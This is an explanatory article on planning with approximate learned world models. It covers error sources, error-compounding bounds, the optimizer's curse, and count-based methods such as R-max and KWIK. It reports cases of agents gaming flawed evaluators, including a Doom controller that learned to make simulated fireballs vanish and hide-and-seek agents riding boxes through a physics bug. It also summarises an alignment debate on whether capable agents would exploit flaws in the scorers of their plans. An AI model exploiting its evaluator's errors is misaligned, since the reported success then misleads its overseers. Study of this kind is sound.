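# Planning with approximate learned world models: how to track where a model's predictions can be trusted

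## What is a learned world model, and why is it only approximate?

A world model is a program that predicts what will follow an action. A robot arm's model, for example, might use the current camera image and a proposed gripper movement to predict the next image. An agent with such a model can simulate different courses of action and carry out the one with the best predicted result. This avoids a lot of real trial and error, which matters most for machines whose errors can cause damage. Model-based reinforcement learning is the field that studies this approach.

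The rules of a learned world model come from training on recorded experience rather than being written by hand. Its predictions therefore tend to be good in situations like the recorded ones and may be badly wrong elsewhere. The planner, which compares courses of action and picks one, uses only these predictions, so it treats good and bad ones alike unless the agent also keeps some record of where the model is reliable.

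### States, actions and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a dynamics function. At each time step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and gives the agent a number, the reward $r_t$. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in every state. The return is the total reward along a trajectory:

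$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the task lasts, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

It does not know $p$, and so it learns a substitute. In the narrow sense that Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, report from reinforcement learning, a world model is a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward model, which predicts the reward. (Other communities use the term more loosely, for video generators among other things.)

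To fit the transition model, the agent collects a log $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions: state, action, next state. Training then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the negative log-likelihood, a loss that the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \hat{P}_\theta(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

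The penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened next. Some models predict a single state instead of a distribution, and their penalty is the distance between the predicted state and the real one. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of robot world models trained on data from 12 robot platforms. These models predict a compressed description of the next camera frame, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the predicted description and the real one. Half of the loss comes from predictions made on real frames, and the other half comes from rollouts, which are trajectories simulated inside the model, with each prediction used as the input to the next.

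Fitting a reward model works the same way, with recorded rewards as the target. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap first trained a transition model on gameplay video. They then attached a small network that outputs a probability distribution over rewards for a given task, and fitted it to the rewards in the dataset.

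### Two ways to plan with a model

RoboJEPA's planner searches for actions at decision time, using one image of the desired end state supplied by an operator. At every step, it looks for the sequence of $H$ actions whose predicted final frame is closest to that image, so it uses distance to the goal instead of a learned reward model. The search uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, simulates each one in the model, keeps the best-scoring fraction, shifts the sampling toward those, and repeats.

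Dreamer 4 plans before it plays, using simulated trajectories that start from recorded situations. The policy picks the actions, the transition model predicts what follows, and the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning then makes the policy more likely to repeat actions that led to better simulated returns than expected. During play, the agent only applies the policy. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

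Model errors affect the two approaches at different times. Search adapts immediately to a new goal, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that it inherits the model's errors at every step. A policy trained in simulation picks up those errors during training, and its designer may not discover them until the policy acts.

### A corridor and a shortcut

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot carries parcels across an office building and can take either of two routes.

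| Route | Trips so far | Predicted return | True expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 998 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Shortcut | 2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The shortcut ends at a door that the robot cannot see when it sets out. The trip earns 10 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut, because the robot then has to turn back. The door is open three times in ten, so the true expected return is $0.3 \times 10 = 3.0$. The door was open both times the robot tried the shortcut, which had a 9% chance of happening, so the model learned to predict a return of 10.0.

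A planner that relies on both predictions takes the shortcut. Its average regret per trip, the return lost by not taking the best available action, is $7.9 - 3.0 = 4.9$. The corridor prediction is also wrong, but only by 0.1, and this error does no harm.

### Where the errors come from

**Thin data** caused the error at the door. Abbas and colleagues observe that a finite dataset will not contain every state and action, and that where the outcome is random, a few samples of the same action may misrepresent the odds. More data helps only if it is relevant, and a 999th trip down the corridor adds nothing about the door. This is a serious problem for physical systems, because the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training set. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives this as one of its main criticisms of static models.

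**Too little capacity** can also make a model inaccurate, even with ample data, because the model is too small to represent what the data contain. Abbas and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a simulated task loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar, with an agent that used short simulated trajectories to speed up its learning. With a large enough transition model, the agent could learn from fewer real steps than the same learner without a model. As they shrank the model, this benefit disappeared, and then planning seriously impaired learning. RoboJEPA's models range from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and in object-handling tasks only those with at least 2 billion reliably kept the gripper closed after a grasp. Smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Acrobot gives clearer evidence about capacity, though, because in at least some of the RoboJEPA comparisons the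 smaller models had also received less training compute.

**Hidden state** means that the agent's observations leave out something the future depends on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that writing down states and actions does not make a Markov decision process correct, because an agent whose state lacks information needed for prediction is solving a different problem. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) altered Atari games to hide state and tested two world-model agents, DreamerV3 and STORM. In one version of Breakout, they hid the ball except in a small window between the blocks and the paddle. DreamerV3's average score fell from about 61 to 11 and STORM's from 24 to 12. A score reflects the policy as well as the model, so they also measured prediction directly. They hid the city blocks in the game BankHeist and compared forecasts from clear and obscured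 starting frames. DreamerV3 predicted somewhat worse from obscured frames and STORM somewhat better, but the spread in DreamerV3's result was twice the size of the effect, so this test provides little evidence about how hidden state affects prediction.

**Randomness** need not make a model wrong. A model that gives the door a 30% chance of being open is exactly right, even though it can't predict whether the door will be open on the next trip. The model is wrong when it predicts one outcome, or too narrow a range of them. Barsainyan and colleagues tested for this error in a version of BankHeist that occasionally teleports the player to another city. They repeated a single action for 1,000 steps in the normal game and in the altered one. The true variance of the outcomes was about 300 higher in the altered game, but the variance that the two models predicted rose by only 0.005 and 0.012. The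 test is rough, because the chance of a teleport was one in a thousand, which means about one teleport per run if it applies at each step.

**A changing world** makes a once-accurate model out of date. In another BankHeist variant, the city blocks switched between visible and invisible every 600 steps. After the switch, the transition model's loss was about 7 times higher for DreamerV3 and 5 times higher for STORM, though this test doesn't separate the effect of change from the effect of hidden state. In a simpler case, the building's staff start propping the door open, and every old trip on which the delivery robot found it shut becomes misleading. Changes for the better are also easy to miss. If a passage opens where the model still predicts a wall, the planner has no reason to go there and collect the data that would correct the model.

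**A loss that rewards average accuracy** can leave large errors standing even when nothing else is amiss. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), another textbook, lists this first among the limitations of the model-based approach: training minimizes prediction error, whereas the agent is after reward. Take the robot's two routes and weight the squared error in each predicted return by that route's share of the trips:

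$$0.998 \times 0.1^2 + 0.002 \times 7^2 \approx 0.108$$

The square root is about 0.33. An engineer who saw only that figure would conclude that the model is typically off by a third of a point. That is true for typical trips, but the one prediction that decides the route is off by 7. The same problem arises in large models trained on camera images. A background texture may fill more of the frame than the object the robot has to pick up, so the model uses capacity on detail that no decision depends on.

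### What more data can and cannot fix

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a prediction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. Abbas and colleagues call its main form parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about which parameter values are right, given the data so far. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and neither more data nor a bigger model reduces it.

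The door involves both kinds of uncertainty. If the robot took the shortcut 1,000 times, its estimate of how often the door is open would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and its predicted return would usually be within 0.3 of the true 3.0. Little epistemic uncertainty would remain. The next trip would still earn either 10 or 0, and the variance of those returns, $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 10^2 = 21$, would not shrink with more trips.

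Whether that variance counts as randomness depends on what the agent can observe. Barsainyan and colleagues split the variance of the next state $s'$, given an observation $o$ and an action $a$, into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid o, a] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}[s' \mid s, a]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s, a]\big]$$

The first term is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew the true state $s$. The second exists only because different true states look the same to the agent. The same split applies to the robot's return, where all 21 units fall in the second term. A camera at the door that reported before the robot set out would remove them, but any number of extra trips without the camera would not.

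Model inadequacy is a third category. Abbas and colleagues use the term when the model class, the set of functions a model can represent, does not include the true one. For example, a transition model might be able to represent a door only as always open or always shut. After 1,000 trips it would settle on "always shut" and predict a return of 0, and further trips would only confirm it. Only a richer model class would help. This is the difficult case for an agent that tracks its own reliability, because having a lot of data looks like a reason for confidence.

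### How reward models go wrong

An error in the transition model alters the rest of a rollout, since the wrong state becomes the next input. An error in the reward model adds a wrong number to the return at that step but doesn't change the simulated trajectory. Reward errors can still be serious, because planners use the reward model to score simulated states, including some that could never exist.

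Talvitie (2018), in *Learning The Reward Function For A Misspecified Model*, examines the usual practice of learning the transition and reward models separately. A flawed transition model may generate states that never occur in the real environment, and it is unclear what reward such states should get. For example, if a door is open 30% of the time, a transition model that outputs one image and minimizes squared error will do best by predicting an average of the open and shut images, with 30% of the weight on the open one. A reward model that scores every real door perfectly has no correct answer for this image, but the planner uses its output anyway. Because accuracy on real states is not enough to bound the error of a plan, Talvitie derives an error bound that accounts for the reward model's behavior on states sampled from the transition model.

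### Why an exact model is out of reach

Better sensors, larger networks and more data all reduce these errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their environment, argues that the errors cannot be eliminated. An agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it cannot store the world in full detail. The world also includes the agent, so a complete model would need to contain a model of the agent as large as the agent itself, leaving no room for anything else.

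Much of the theory of learning relies on an assumption called realizability. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a prior probability, and shifts probability toward those that predict well. Realizability means that the prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. An agent too small to store even one fully correct hypothesis violates this assumption.

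Some guarantees still hold. The agent's total log loss will never exceed that of any hypothesis $h$ in its set by more than $\log(1/\pi(h))$, where $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. But Demski and Garrabrant note that probabilities may be miscalibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever. The last of these can happen when a coin is fair but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 or that it is 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds never settle, and from time to time the agent becomes almost certain of one of the two hypotheses, though both are false.

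For planning, the more worrying problem is that good predictions may not lead to good actions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment but cannot itself be computed. The bound on AIXI's prediction loss holds even without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among those it considers, but all known proofs that it acts well rely on that assumption.

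Proponents of the size argument acknowledge that it does not rule out an exact description of the world, because a short description can specify a large world. An agent might hold the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions and still fit inside the world they describe. But it could not work out most of the consequences, which a planner needs, so the model it can actually use is approximate either way. The argument does not establish how approximate that model is. The robot's model of the corridor, for example, is not exact, but an error of 0.1 is no reason to avoid the corridor.

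## How does a planner go wrong where its model is wrong?

A planner ranks plans by predicted return, so a model's errors harm planning to the extent that predicted and true return differ. Small errors can add up to a large one over a hundred-step rollout.

### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration, bounds the difference between a policy's return in the real world and its return in the model. Suppose that all rewards, real and predicted, lie between 0 and $R$, and that each predicted reward is within $e_r$ of the true one. Suppose also that for every state and action, the predicted distribution over next states is within $e_p$ of the true one in total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a door is open 30% of the time and the model predicts 31%,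 the total variation is 0.01.

Write $V_t$ for the true expected return from step $t$ onward and $\hat{V}_t$ for the model's prediction of it. Their difference splits up as

$$V_t - \hat{V}_t = (r - \hat{r}) + (P - \hat{P})\hat{V}_{t+1} + P(V_{t+1} - \hat{V}_{t+1})$$

where $PV$ means the average of $V$ over next states drawn from $P$. The reward error $r - \hat{r}$ is at most $e_r$. The term with $P - \hat{P}$ is the cost of predicting the wrong next states. At most a share $e_p$ of the probability is in the wrong place, and moving it cannot change the return by more than what remains to be earned, which is $(H-t-1)R$. What is left over is the original difference one step later, so the same argument applies again, all the way to the last step. Adding up the steps gives

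$$|V_0 - \hat{V}_0| \le \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big[e_r + (H-t-1)R\,e_p\big] = H e_r + \tfrac{1}{2}H(H-1)R\,e_p$$

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the bound in this form in *Dual-Frontier*, a theory of when an agent can trust its world model.

With $R = 1$, $e_r = 0$ and $e_p = 0.01$, the predicted return can be off by at most 0.45 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps, and by at most 49.5 out of 100 over 100 steps. Making the horizon 10 times longer makes the bound 110 times larger. A reward error of 0.01 per step would add only 1 to the bound over 100 steps, because it affects only the reward at that step, while a transition error can affect every reward after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward error is less severe than transition error. That comparison assumes the reward model is accurate in every state, including the impossible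 ones that Talvitie was concerned about.

The lemma is loose for long horizons. With these numbers, the bound reaches the maximum possible return at 201 steps and is useless from there on. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the slack to a kind of double counting. The usual proof misplaces a fresh $e_p$ of probability at every step, which eventually comes to more than all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which model and world still agree, and show that it is at least $(1-e_p)^t$ after $t$ steps. With $R = 1$ and $e_r = 0$, the exact worst case is then

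$$H - \frac{1-(1-e_p)^H}{e_p}$$

This is 0.44 at $H = 10$ and 36.6 at $H = 100$. The lemma was nearly exact for the short horizon and about a third too high for the long one.

Lobel and Parr's worst-case example has two states. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the second gives no reward and has no exit. The model differs from the real environment only in the small chance of moving from the first state to the second. Suppose, with the same rewards, that a robot on a ledge has a 1% chance of falling at each step, but its model omits falls. The model predicts a return of 100 for a walk of 100 steps. The true average is 63.4, and the robot has only a 37% chance of still being on the ledge at the end.

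The worst case occurs only when a mistake can't be undone. On flat ground, where the robot loses one step's reward and then gets up, the same missing 1% leads to a loss of about 1 point in 100. One-step accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a long plan unless one also knows how easily mistakes in the task can be undone.

Where the model's errors occur also matters. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap between a policy's true and predicted return equals the sum of the model's one-step errors, each weighted by the model's own estimate of the return that follows and averaged over the states and actions the policy actually visits. Errors elsewhere don't affect the gap. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a related version of the lemma, with one term for the model's error and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Planning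 tends to increase the second term because it looks for behavior better than what the agent did before.

### Close everywhere, or only in places

If the predicted return is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return for every policy, the planner's regret is at most $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the model overestimates the return of the chosen policy by $\varepsilon$ and underestimates the return of the best policy by $\varepsilon$. Lobel and Parr use this argument to turn a bound on prediction error into a bound on regret.

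Writers on AI alignment make the same argument about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what someone really wants. If a proxy is close to the real goal everywhere, even unlimited optimization of it does little harm. When optimizing a proxy ends badly, the proxy must have been far from the real goal somewhere, usually outside the region where people had checked it. On this view, the harm comes from the proxy's failure to generalize rather than from approximation itself.

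The planner maximizes return, so $\varepsilon$ has to be an error in return, and small errors per step can add up to a large one. This is how the planner lost a third of the return on the ledge with an error of 1% per step. With $e_p = 0.01$ everywhere, $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.44 over 10 steps and the regret is at most 0.88, but over 100 steps $\varepsilon$ can be 36.6. The model is still close at every step, but its predicted return is no longer a close proxy for the true one. The predicted return can be badly wrong because of a large error in one place (the door) or small errors over many steps (the ledge), and shorter rollouts help mainly with the ledge. An error in return that is small everywhere can still reverse the order of two nearly tied plans, but choosing the worse one then loses little return.

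The argument requires the proxy to be close everywhere, which a finite sample can't establish. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows this for world models that a language model writes as programs. A check samples transitions and compares them with the program's predictions. A program can pass this check, yet a planner that uses it to play can still lose because the sampled transitions never involved some rule that matters. If a rule comes up in a fraction $p$ of transitions, a check of $n$ independent samples misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a rule that comes up once in a thousand transitions, a check of 500 samples misses it 61% of the time.

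### Why the chosen plan tends to be an overrated one

A planner tends to choose options whose value its model overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate turns out worse than estimated on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Each estimate is the option's true value plus an error. An option can rank first because its true value is high, because its error is positive, or both, so the top-ranked option's error is positive more often than not.

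The effect is easiest to see when all the options are equally good and only the errors separate them. If the errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, the best-looking of three options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figure is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Growth is slow after that, and a million options give about 4.9. When the options really differ, the disappointment is smaller, because a good option often wins on merit. (Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 because a mistake in their simulation had made some of the numbers for this case wrong. The pattern survived.)

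In the delivery robot example, the estimates are not equally reliable. The corridor's estimate rests on 998 trips and would hardly change if the robot collected them again, while the shortcut's rests on only two. With a door that is open three times in ten, two trips give an average return of 10 with probability 9%, 5 with probability 42% and 0 with probability 49%. The mean of these is 3.0, the shortcut's true expected return, so the estimate is unbiased. But the planner takes the shortcut only when its estimate beats 8.0, which happens only when the estimate is 10, and so 7 too high.

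More options make this worse. If the building had ten such shortcuts, each with its own door and two recorded trips, the probability that at least one would show a perfect 10 is 61%. With fifty, it is 99%, so a planner that trusts its estimates would nearly always take a shortcut, even though all of them are bad routes.

Planners that search over action sequences consider far more options than that. With four possible actions, there are 256 four-step plans and about a million ten-step plans. Similar plans share most of their errors, so the effective number of options is smaller than the count. This helps little, because an overrated region then contains many high-scoring plans, and the cross-entropy method, which resamples around its best candidates, will concentrate its samples there.

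Selection also explains why a worst-case bound matters in practice. Along an arbitrary plan, some of the model's errors raise the predicted return and others lower it, so they partly cancel. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return favors plans whose errors mostly raise it, so the errors cancel less.

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, an approach they describe as disciplined skepticism. Reinforcement learning has a related remedy called pessimism, which lowers an option's predicted value in proportion to the uncertainty about that value.

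### An agent that won only inside its model

The best-known early case of model exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which shares its title with a 2026 work. They trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counted as solving the task.

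The agent had three networks. The first compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The second, the transition model, predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The third, a controller with only 1,088 parameters, chose the moves. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the first two networks on them. They then trained the controller entirely inside the simulated game, using an evolutionary search that tries many parameter settings and shifts toward those that keep the player alive longest.

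In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing in some of the games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move to make it vanish, but neither trick works in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute these failures to the controller reaching states unlike those in the training data, where the model was wrong. The controller also received the transition model's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

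They then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. Random play scored 210 in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The top row has the largest gap, but it is an odd example of exploitation. At that temperature the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so the controller had no attacks to get around or learn from. Its score of 193 is also too close to random play's 210 to show that it did worse than random. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a search will exploit a model's flaws. The rest of the table suggests that adding noise partly helps, because a noisier model is harder to exploit, but too much noise makes the model too hard to learn in.

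Hand-written simulators have the same weakness. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, places the Doom case next to one in which hide-and-seek agents learned to ride on top of boxes. The physics engine let an agent push itself along even when it was not touching the ground. A programmer can find and patch such a bug, whereas a learned model's flaws are spread through its parameters.

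Two more recent results offer weaker evidence. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, reports that DreamerV3 predicted rewards 50 times higher than the real ones in a maze task with very sparse rewards, but the real rewards were close to zero, so even a modest overestimate would give a large ratio. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared planners on a small 12-step task. Planning with an exactly correct program scored 7.5, a simple rule of thumb 5.0 and random actions 3.8. Planning two steps ahead with a language model's predictions scored 0.0. The software treated an action as having no effect when the language model's reply was unreadable, so the zero reflects both false predictions and formatting failures. The result still shows that planning with a bad enough model can be worse than not planning.

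### Values learned from impossible states

The Doom controller failed because simulated events were too favorable. *Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues, 2020) describes a less visible failure, in which simulated states corrupt what the agent has learned about real ones.

Dyna learns from real steps and from extra steps simulated by a model. For each state and action, the agent stores a value, its estimate of the return that will follow. After each step, real or simulated, it moves that value toward the reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. If the model predicts a next state that cannot exist, the agent still looks up a value for it. That value is essentially arbitrary, but the agent uses it to update the value of the real state. Real experience never corrects the nonexistent state's value directly, because the agent can't visit that state.

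Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) tested this in an expanded version of the work, *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. They used a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the center and a border that the agent cannot enter. Their model was perfect except that it predicted a step toward the border would lead into it, and they gave every state a high starting value. They then ran five versions of Dyna for 250,000 steps each. Three versions let the values of simulated states affect those of real states. These versions soon stopped improving, and their agents headed for the border instead of the goal. The other two ran the model backward, from a real state to states that might have preceded it, so values spread only from real states to simulated ones. Both learned the task.

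That world was built to produce the failure, so the follow-up tests with learned models matter more. On two simple games, Catcher and Puddleworld, the three vulnerable versions did worse than Q-learning, the same learner without a model. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, two of the three did better than Q-learning. One of the two protected versions also did worse than Q-learning on Puddleworld, probably because it spread values too slowly. The leak is real, but it does not explain all the differences between the methods.

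### Errors that make a model too gloomy

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates, because the planner tries the plans it overrates. Suppose the delivery robot updates its estimate after every trip. When it takes the shortcut a third time, the door is probably shut. If so, the average over three trips falls to 6.7, below the corridor's 8.0, and the robot goes back to the corridor. Suppose instead that the door is open nine times in ten, so that the shortcut is worth 9.0, but was shut on both early trips. The estimate is 0, so the planner never takes the shortcut again and gets no new data to correct the estimate. The robot loses an average of 1.0 per trip for as long as it works there.

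Aminmansour and colleagues make the same observation about falsely low values in Dyna, which keep the agent away from places where the model is wrong. They let the model keep learning while the agent acted, which should help when a falsely high value draws the agent to such a place. In their experiments, the vulnerable versions generally still did worse than the best protected one.

*Trust, but Verify* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź et al., 2020) describes a common error of this kind in planners that search a graph of discrete states. In what the paper calls a false loop, the model predicts that an action leads back to a state already on the graph when it really leads to a new one. Since a search gains nothing by revisiting a state, it drops that branch and everything beyond it. The paper reports that false loops hinder exploration, and that guiding the search with estimates of the model's uncertainty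 largely removes the problem.

In *GLIB* (2020), an agent explores by planning toward goals it picks at random. For exploration, a plan that fails is ideal because the failure is useful data. The only harmful outcome is finding no plan when one exists, and the agent then falls back on a random action. This is sensible in a simulation, where a failed plan does no damage. It is dangerous for a robot on a real ledge, which could fall if its model wrongly predicts that a plan will work.

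### Would a capable agent look for the flaws?

The Doom agent's search kept whatever scored well, and some of what scored well depended on flaws in the model, so the agent exploited those flaws without looking for them. Alignment researchers have argued about whether a much more capable agent that can reason about its own planning would also exploit errors in whatever scores its plans.

The dispute began with an argument against two kinds of design. In one, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, and the actor aims only for a high score. The other scores every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. In both, a plan that scores well because of an error in the scoring counts as a success, and a stronger search finds more such plans. The argument's proponents doubt that anyone can write a scoring rule that holds up against a superhuman search, even for a goal as simple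 as making diamonds. They think capable agents need not have this problem, though. They compare a child who wants to work hard with a child who wants a parent to judge that they are working hard. As the children grow cleverer, only the second has a reason to study the parent's blind spots.

Critics reply that the agent's motives don't matter if it plans by search. Suppose an agent picks its moves by tree search and scores the outcomes with a learned network. The search returns whatever scores highest, so if the network overrates something strange, the search will tend to return it. Training corrects the flaws that come up in training, but new situations bring new ones. The corrections may also change only the scoring network, leaving the agent just as inclined to try strange plans.

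The proponents answer that a capable agent also decides how to plan. It builds on methods that have worked before and has no reason to look for quirks in its own judgment, just as a person who wants a good plan doesn't hire someone to write the most convincing-looking one. The proponents think their critics move too quickly from showing that an agent could steer toward a flaw to concluding that it will.

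Both sides accept that brute-force search exploits a model's errors. They disagree mostly about how closely a capable agent's planning resembles brute-force search, and the early cases don't settle this. The Doom controller, with 1,088 parameters, was too small to reflect on its own planning, so that result shows only that search is enough to exploit errors.

The argument was also mainly about learned evaluators, such as value networks and models of human approval, not transition models. This distinction matters little for a planner that simply maximizes predicted return, because an overly favorable predicted transition raises a plan's score just as an evaluator's overestimate does. RoboJEPA's search and Dreamer 4's training in simulation both simply maximize predicted return.

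## How can an agent record which situations it has learned well enough?

The simplest reliability record is a count. For each state and action, the agent stores the number of times it has tried that action in that state. Counts are useful because statistics relates them to error. If the agent estimates the probability $p$ of a yes-or-no outcome from $n$ independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

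$$\Pr\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 gives $n = \ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4$, so 185 trials are enough to estimate the probability within 0.1 at 95% confidence. With two trials, the margin at the same confidence is 0.96. The delivery robot had taken the shortcut twice, so its data were compatible with almost any probability that the door would be open, and with a return anywhere from 0.4 to 10.

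### Known and unknown pairs

An agent that counts its trials still needs a rule for how many are enough and what to do until then. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives both in the E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit) algorithm. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. After $m$ visits the state becomes known, meaning the model's estimates for it are very probably accurate enough for planning $T$ steps ahead. The simulation lemma determines how accurate the estimates must be, and so how large $m$ must be.

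On reaching a known state, the agent builds a reduced model. It contains the known states plus one extra state that stands for everything unknown and has no exit. The agent then plans twice. In the first plan the extra state pays nothing, so the best policy earns its reward among the known states. In the second plan only the extra state pays, so the best policy is the one most likely to reach unknown territory within $T$ steps. The agent follows the first plan if its return is close to the best achievable, and otherwise the second. (Kearns and Singh first assume that the agent knows the best achievable return, then remove the assumption.)

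One of the two plans always works. Suppose that every policy confined to the known states falls short of the best return by more than $\alpha$. The best policy must then earn at least $\alpha$ from trajectories that leave the known states. If no trajectory can earn more than $G$, the best policy leaves with probability at least $\alpha/G$, so the agent can use the reduced model to find a policy with a fair chance of leaving. Each time the agent leaves, it adds a visit to some unknown state. The number of states is finite and each needs only $m$ visits, so the exploring eventually stops.

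*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) needs only one plan. The agent flags every state-action pair as known or unknown. Until a pair is known, the model treats it as giving the highest possible reward and leading to a fictitious state that gives the same reward forever. After $m$ trials of the pair, the agent replaces these assumptions with the frequencies it has observed. The planner just maximizes predicted return. If the chosen plan is likely to reach an unknown pair, the agent collects data it needs, so the attraction to overrated options that ruined the Doom controller is useful here. If not, the plan has scored at least as well as alternatives whose returns were overestimated, so it is close to the best in the real world too.

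With $m = 185$ and a highest possible return of 10, the delivery robot would take the shortcut another 183 times, at an average loss of 4.9 per trip, or about 900 in all. It would then almost certainly go back to the corridor and stay there. The robot would lose more than if it just updated its average, but the extra trips protect against giving up for good after two unlucky early trips on a shortcut that is better than the corridor.

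### What the guarantees promise

Similar theorems for both algorithms guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's average reward comes within a small margin of the best achievable after a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the mixing time $T$. The mixing time is how long a good policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run level. Earlier proofs for general Markov decision processes held only in the limit of infinite experience.

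A polynomial bound can still be very large. R-max's proof sets $m$ to at least $(4NTR/\varepsilon)^3$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the mixing time and $R$ the highest reward. With 100 states, a mixing time of 10, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent would have to try every state-action pair 64 trillion times. Anyone who runs the algorithm has to choose a far smaller $m$, which the proof doesn't cover.

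The theorems also offer little protection against mistakes that can't be undone. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge a policy by its value from the worst starting state, and say their results matter mainly where the agent can get from any state to any other. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess that a single wrong action will trap it somewhere bad. If a robot on a ledge has never tried stepping off, R-max gives that action the top score. An agent that faces such risks can treat unknown pairs as bad instead of good, or it can ask a mentor when it is unsure, as in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025).

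### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

E3 and R-max both rely on a learner that separates what it can predict from what it can't. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives a general definition of such a learner, usually called KWIK. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is more than $\varepsilon$ from the truth, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$. After each "I don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a fixed bound, ideally a polynomial one.

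The definition allows an adversary to choose the inputs. This suits planning because each new plan takes the agent to different states, so a guarantee that assumed a fixed distribution of inputs would no longer apply.

Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that has to find which of three paths has the lowest total cost. Each edge has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent first walks the middle path, which costs 13, and learns that an edge with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these data exactly. With those weights, each of the other two paths would cost 14, so an agent that relied on them would take the middle path forever.

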